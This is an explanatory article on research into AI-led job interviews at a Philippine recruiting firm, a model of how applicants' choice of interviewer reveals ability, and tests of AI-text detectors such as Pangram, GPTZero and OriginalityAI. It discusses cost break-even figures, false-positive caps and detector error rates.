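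All the data come from one firm hiring for one type of entry-level job. Interviews for such jobs are short and follow a set guide, and PSG can use almost any number of suitable people. By contrast, when a company is choosing one engineer from five finalists, hiring one means turning down the others.

### Jabarian's position at PSG

On 1 August 2025, after the study had finished but before the paper's first version came out, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position as PSG's Chief AI Economist. He also renewed his research partnership with the firm for five years, which gives him access to data and future experiments. Jabarian and Henkel disclose both in the paper. They state that PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis, the writing or the decision to publish, and that neither author had a conflict of interest during the study.

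Even without a salary, a researcher who had spent years looking for a willing firm benefits greatly from this kind of access, and PSG benefits from evidence that its AI works. The preregistration limits how much these interests could have affected the main results, which are simple counts from a randomised comparison. The authors had more freedom in explaining those results. Only an experiment at an unconnected firm would settle whether the results hold elsewhere.

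### Other evidence on AI interviews

Jabarian and Henkel cite an experiment by James Choi and colleagues in which AI agents were less effective than human callers at collecting debts. A debt collector has to pressure people who would rather not pay, whereas job applicants usually want to answer the interviewer's questions.

In a 2026 study closer to PSG's case, using AI for first-round interviews saved time and money but changed how candidates behaved, and the AI couldn't detect when they exaggerated their qualifications (Melancon, 2026, *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*). Exaggeration might explain some of the better grades at PSG, but probably not all of them, because people who got an offer by exaggerating should have failed the later checks more often or done worse at work.

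Many automated interviews also differ considerably from PSG's. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on interviews in which applicants submit answers online without talking to anyone, and on AI that assesses those answers. PSG's applicants had a live conversation and a human judge, so the results from PSG provide little evidence about systems that have neither.

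Some people now avoid AI interviews altogether. Cawley (2026), in *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews*, reported that impersonal AI interviewers were putting candidates off, and Hale (2026), in *It would make me think twice about applying*, described a similar reaction a week later. Everyone in the PSG experiment had already applied, so the 5% refusal rate doesn't indicate how many people would have stayed away if they had known about the AI interview beforehand. People who already have a job can also be choosier than young applicants looking for entry-level work, so firms that recruit experienced staff could lose more applicants.

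### Advice to firms and the next project

Jabarian mainly advises firms to run their own randomised tests. "AI vendors love flashy numbers," he told Poets&Quants for Execs in *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*. In Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?*, he argued that surveys asking whether people use AI are a limited way to measure its impact, and said that PSG now uses randomised trials to decide how to deploy its own AI. He has told Chicago Booth that current voice AI is probably best suited to structured roles with many applicants.

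The paper's estimates of cost point the same way. If setting up the AI costs $F$, and each interview costs $c_H$ with a human and $c_{AI}$ with the AI, the firm recovers its money after

$$n^*=\frac{F}{c_H-c_{AI}}$$

interviews. With a set-up cost of $10,000, a human interview at $2.48 (the estimate for the Philippines) and an AI interview at $1.30, that is about 8,500 interviews. In a high-wage country, where a human interview might cost $6.37, it is fewer than 2,000. At the highest AI price that Jabarian and Henkel considered, $3.03, the AI never pays for itself in the Philippines. These are rough figures based partly on a comparable vendor's prices in 2025, and they leave out any extra time that recruiters spend reviewing conversations they did not have.

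Jabarian's Microsoft-funded project with Henkel and Reshidi is about adoption across the industry. The fully automated hiring systems it considers would remove the human decision that PSG kept in every group. Many people in this market apply to several recruiting firms at once, so someone who makes a poor impression on one recruiter may do better with the next. If every firm adopted much the same AI interviewer, that person might get the same result everywhere.

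## Rules for using AI: choice of interviewer and detection of AI text

PSG let a fifth of the applicants in the interview experiment choose between a human and an AI interviewer, and 78% of them chose the AI. The firm had feared that people wouldn't turn up to talk to an AI, and Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review that offering the choice was a way to find out. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI, according to the paper's abstract as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025).

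The other 22% preferred a human. But when PSG assigned applicants to the AI, only about 5% of interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to it. Most people who prefer a human therefore seem willing to be interviewed by an AI.

Jabarian told Poets&Quants for Execs that the preference for AI was "not just a convenience issue", but convenience could still explain much of it. The AI was usually available sooner, and people who badly need a job may care most about speed. If they also tend to have lower test scores, lower scorers would choose the AI more often even if nobody considered which interviewer would make them look better.

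In *Choice as Signal*, Jabarian and Reshidi assume that applicants do think about this, and work out what happens when a firm learns from their choices.

### How a choice can reveal ability

Suppose a firm has 50 strong and 50 weak applicants and hires everyone who passes an interview. A careful interviewer passes 90% of strong applicants and 10% of weak ones. An erratic interviewer passes 70% of strong applicants and 30% of weak ones. Strong applicants have a better chance with the careful interviewer and weak applicants with the erratic one, so if applicants know how good they are, the firm can tell which are strong by which interviewer they choose.

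| Rule | Strong applicants hired | Weak applicants hired |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 40 | 10 |
| Free choice, firm ignores it | 45 | 15 |
| Free choice, firm secretly uses it | 45 | 0 |
| Free choice, everyone knows it counts | 45 | 5 |

If the firm ignores the choice, it hires more strong and weak applicants, and it loses overall if a bad hire costs more than a good one brings in. If it secretly uses the choice, it can reject everyone who picked the erratic interviewer. Once applicants realise this, the weak ones pick the careful interviewer too, and 10% of them pass.

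Jabarian and Reshidi's model gives results in the same directions, according to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*. If the firm ignores which interviewer applicants choose, workers gain and the firm loses. If it uses the choice without applicants knowing, it hires much more accurately, but weak applicants lose. When both sides understand how the choice is used, the firm and strong applicants gain slightly, while weak applicants are still worse off than under random assignment. In the example above, though, weak applicants do no worse than if the firm had sent everyone to the careful interviewer. Their loss comes from accurate screening, which the firm can also get without offering a choice.

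HCL Review's *AI Adoption as Screening Design*, a consultancy's article, gives more detail. Its estimates need some caution because it calls them preliminary and credits them to Jabarian and Henkel, although the model it describes appears to be the one with Reshidi. In this account, applicants differ in language and analytical skill, know their own strengths, and choose the interviewer more likely to make them look good. Each interviewer measures each skill with some error, and the firm hires on a weighted estimate of the two skills.

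An interviewer with smaller errors has higher "precision". Estimated precision for language is nearly the same for humans (7.95) and the AI (7.86), but for analytical skill the AI's is higher, at 9.66 compared with 7.55 for humans.

Given these estimates, it is puzzling that low scorers were more likely to choose the AI. If the AI is about as precise on language and more precise on analytical skill, weak applicants should prefer a human. They may have thought the AI would be easier to impress, which was a reasonable guess because it did lead to more offers, or they may just have wanted the earlier slot. The reason doesn't matter to a firm that only wants to predict who will do well, but it matters for the welfare results, because someone who chose the AI for the earlier slot may not switch after learning that the choice counts against them.

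It's also unclear how much a recruiter who already has the test score can learn from the choice of interviewer. The choice helps only if it predicts differences between applicants with the same test and interview results.

### Using both interviewers

According to Chicago Booth, overall welfare in the simulations was highest when the firm combined human and AI screening. HCL Review reports that giving everyone both interviews led to about 7% more offers and 24% fewer involuntary separations than using either interviewer alone. The gain was smaller when each interviewer assessed only the skill it measures better.

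Two interviews help because their errors partly cancel. In models of this kind, precision usually means one divided by the variance of the error, and the precisions of independent measurements add. For language, the combined precision would be $7.95+7.86=15.81$, which would make the typical error about 29% smaller than with one interview. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because someone who is ill or nervous that day may do badly in both interviews.

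By Jabarian and Henkel's cost estimates, adding a $1.30 AI interview to each of 10,000 human interviews would cost $13,000 before set-up. At the human group's offer rate, a 7% increase in offers would be about 61 more, at a little over $200 per additional offer. The model measures workers' welfare by employment rates, so it leaves out the time they spend on an extra interview and whether they would rather talk to a person or an AI.

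No group in the experiment had both interviews, so the results for combined screening come entirely from the model. PSG randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two, so the choice group as a whole can safely be compared with the other two groups. Within the choice group, those who chose the AI may differ from the rest in many ways. PSG also did not randomise whether recruiters took the choice into account, or whether applicants expected them to. The comparison of the three scenarios therefore depends on the model's assumptions about what people know and want.

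In the model, a right to choose a human interviewer protects weak applicants only if the employer ignores their choice. Chicago Booth suggests that policymakers may need to limit how firms use data on these choices or require firms to assign interviewers arbitrarily. A ban on using the choice would be hard to enforce at a firm like PSG, where recruiters know whether a human or an AI conducted each interview.

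Reshidi said in Florida State University's *FSU economics professor studying AI’s impact on hiring* (2026) that the team is less interested in whether AI can replace people than in where people and AI together do better than either alone. The team will contribute a chapter to a volume due in January 2027. Jabarian lists another field experiment on automated hiring decisions, with Reshidi, Henkel and Ruru Hoong, as being in the design phase.

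### How well did detectors work in 2025?

Employers learn less from résumés and cover letters now that applicants can improve them with a language model. Teachers have a similar problem with essays, and shopping sites with reviews. One response is to use software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas tested four of these detectors and proposed a way to choose among them.

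A detector gives each text a score $s$ between 0 and 1 and flags it as AI-written if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. It can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of AI texts that it misses:

$$\mathrm{FPR}(\tau)=\Pr(s\ge\tau\mid\text{human}),\qquad \mathrm{FNR}(\tau)=\Pr(s<\tau\mid\text{AI})$$

Raising the threshold means fewer false accusations but more missed AI text.

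Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. They then had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write 1,992 passages of similar length and content. Three of the four detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, are commercial. The fourth is an open-source version of RoBERTa trained to recognise the output of GPT-2, a much older model.

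Jabarian and Imas first picked the best threshold for each detector in each genre. With these thresholds, Pangram wrongly flagged at most 0.75% of the human texts in any genre and missed at most 2% of the AI texts. GPTZero's highest rates were 2.4% and 7%, and OriginalityAI's were 2.2% and 4.5%. These figures understate the detectors' error rates, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds using the same passages on which they counted the errors. No school or employer would have known in advance that Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels.

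Results at a single fixed threshold are closer to what an ordinary user would get.

| Detector (2025, threshold 0.5) | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed, by generating model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.00% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.3–2.9% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.11% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa misses little AI text only because it flags nearly everything as AI-written. OriginalityAI's worst results were on text by Claude Opus 4, so its miss rate depends heavily on which model people use.

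Passages of under 50 words were harder to classify. Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of the human-written ones as AI, depending on the genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. Pangram missed 22% of the short news passages by Claude Opus 4 and GPTZero missed 44%, but judging from the rates, there were only nine of these. GPTZero also missed 20% of Gemini's short restaurant reviews, compared with 7% for Pangram. OriginalityAI did not accept some short passages, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of this test.

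They also ran the AI passages through a commercial tool meant to disguise AI text. GPTZero then missed about half or more of them in most genres. OriginalityAI missed about 5% of the longer texts and up to 21% of the shorter ones. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer texts and most of the shorter ones.

### Capping false accusations

Detectors use their scores differently, so setting all of them to 0.5 doesn't make them equally cautious. Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution should instead start from a "policy cap", the highest rate of false accusation it will accept. It runs each detector on texts that it knows people wrote and finds the lowest threshold that keeps false positives within the cap $\alpha$:

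$$\tau(\alpha)=\min\{\tau:\mathrm{FPR}(\tau)\le\alpha\}$$

It then compares how much AI text each detector misses at its own $\tau(\alpha)$.

In their tests, only Pangram met a 0.5% cap on false positives without missing much more AI text. GPTZero and OriginalityAI did much better with a 1% cap. GPTZero gives most texts a score close to 0 or 1, so changing the threshold has little effect on its false positive rate, which was 0.71% at thresholds of both 0.1 and 0.9. RoBERTa missed most AI text at every cap.

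A cap of 0.5% allows at most 50 wrong flags per 10,000 human texts on average. This doesn't mean that only 0.5% of flags are wrong. If a share $\pi$ of all texts is AI-written, the share of flags that fall on human writers is

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\pi)}{\alpha(1-\pi)+(1-\mathrm{FNR})\,\pi}$$

Take a detector that wrongly flags exactly 0.5% of human texts and misses 2% of AI texts, and run it on 10,000 texts:

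| AI-written texts | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,900 | 25 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 980 | 45 | 4.4% |
| 100 | 98 | 49.5 | 34% |
| 10 | 9.8 | 50 | 84% |

A flag from the same detector could therefore be reasonable evidence on a site full of AI-written reviews but poor evidence in a class where almost nobody cheats. A writer's risk of being wrongly flagged at least once also grows with each text checked. For a student who hands in 20 essays, it is 9.5% if the errors are independent.

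An institution also needs enough human-written text to check that it has met the cap. As a rule of thumb, if a detector makes no errors on $n$ texts, its true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. Pangram's zero errors on 1,992 passages are good evidence that it meets a cap of 0.5%, but with zero errors on only 192 résumés, its true error rate there could still be about 1.6%. Jabarian and Imas also report results for a cap of 0.01%, which their sample is far too small to verify.

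### Newer detectors and partly AI-written text

The 2025 error rates are out of date. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions of the three commercial detectors available in June 2026. It used 495 passages of about 500 words each, written by 99 people who write blogs, fiction or scientific papers, along with text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote some passages from a basic prompt and others in the style of a particular author.

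| Detector (June 2026, default setting) | Human text wrongly flagged | Basic AI text missed | Style imitation missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| OriginalityAI | 4% | under 1% | 18% |

GPTZero had more false positives than OriginalityAI in the 2025 table and fewer in this one, though the two tables also use different texts. OriginalityAI's errors were mostly in fiction, where it flagged 10% of the human passages, compared with 1% of blog posts. An institution that checks only a detector's average false positive rate against a cap could therefore still treat one group of writers much worse than the rest. Pangram and GPTZero each had no false positives in 495 texts, but that result is compatible with a rate of about 0.6%, so it doesn't establish that they meet a 0.5% cap.

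Style imitation was most effective in scientific writing, where Pangram missed 25% of the AI passages, GPTZero 24% and OriginalityAI 29%. Pangram missed 48% of the scientific passages written by Gemini. These misses mainly make AI text harder to catch, and only slightly increase the share of flags that are wrong. If 10% of texts are AI-written and the detector misses 25% of them, 5.7% of flags are wrong, compared with 4.4% in the example above.

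A single author or model wrote each passage in Epoch AI's test, so Epoch AI counted a verdict of "Mixed" from Pangram or GPTZero as a miss. Counting "Mixed" as a detection would lower the miss rate on style imitation to 6.1% for Pangram and 8.8% for GPTZero. The test didn't measure how well either detector handles a human draft that AI has rewritten.

Jabarian and Imas recognise that a model may have written a whole text, rephrased a non-native speaker's draft or only corrected the grammar. They suggest a strict cap in education, so that light help is unlikely to trigger a flag. But if a school sets the cap using only unaided writing, it can't be sure how often essays with corrected grammar will be flagged. If the school allows such help, it should include those essays among the texts it uses to set the threshold.

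The policy cap and the arithmetic of wrong flags apply to any detector. The thresholds, miss rates and rankings apply only to the detector versions tested, and a company can update its detector without notice. Jabarian and Imas therefore recommend regular public audits, similar to stress tests for banks. Checking for false accusations requires only texts known to be written by people, but these are getting harder to find. Both studies used old writing to be sure no modern language model had been involved, and it may not represent what students and job applicants write now.

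Miss rates are harder to keep up to date, because they depend on which models people use and how hard they try to hide their use of AI. Writers can respond to a detection rule, just as applicants can respond once they know their choice of interviewer counts. Jabarian and Reshidi's model includes such responses, but the policy cap doesn't. Jabarian and Imas leave a game-theoretic treatment to future work.
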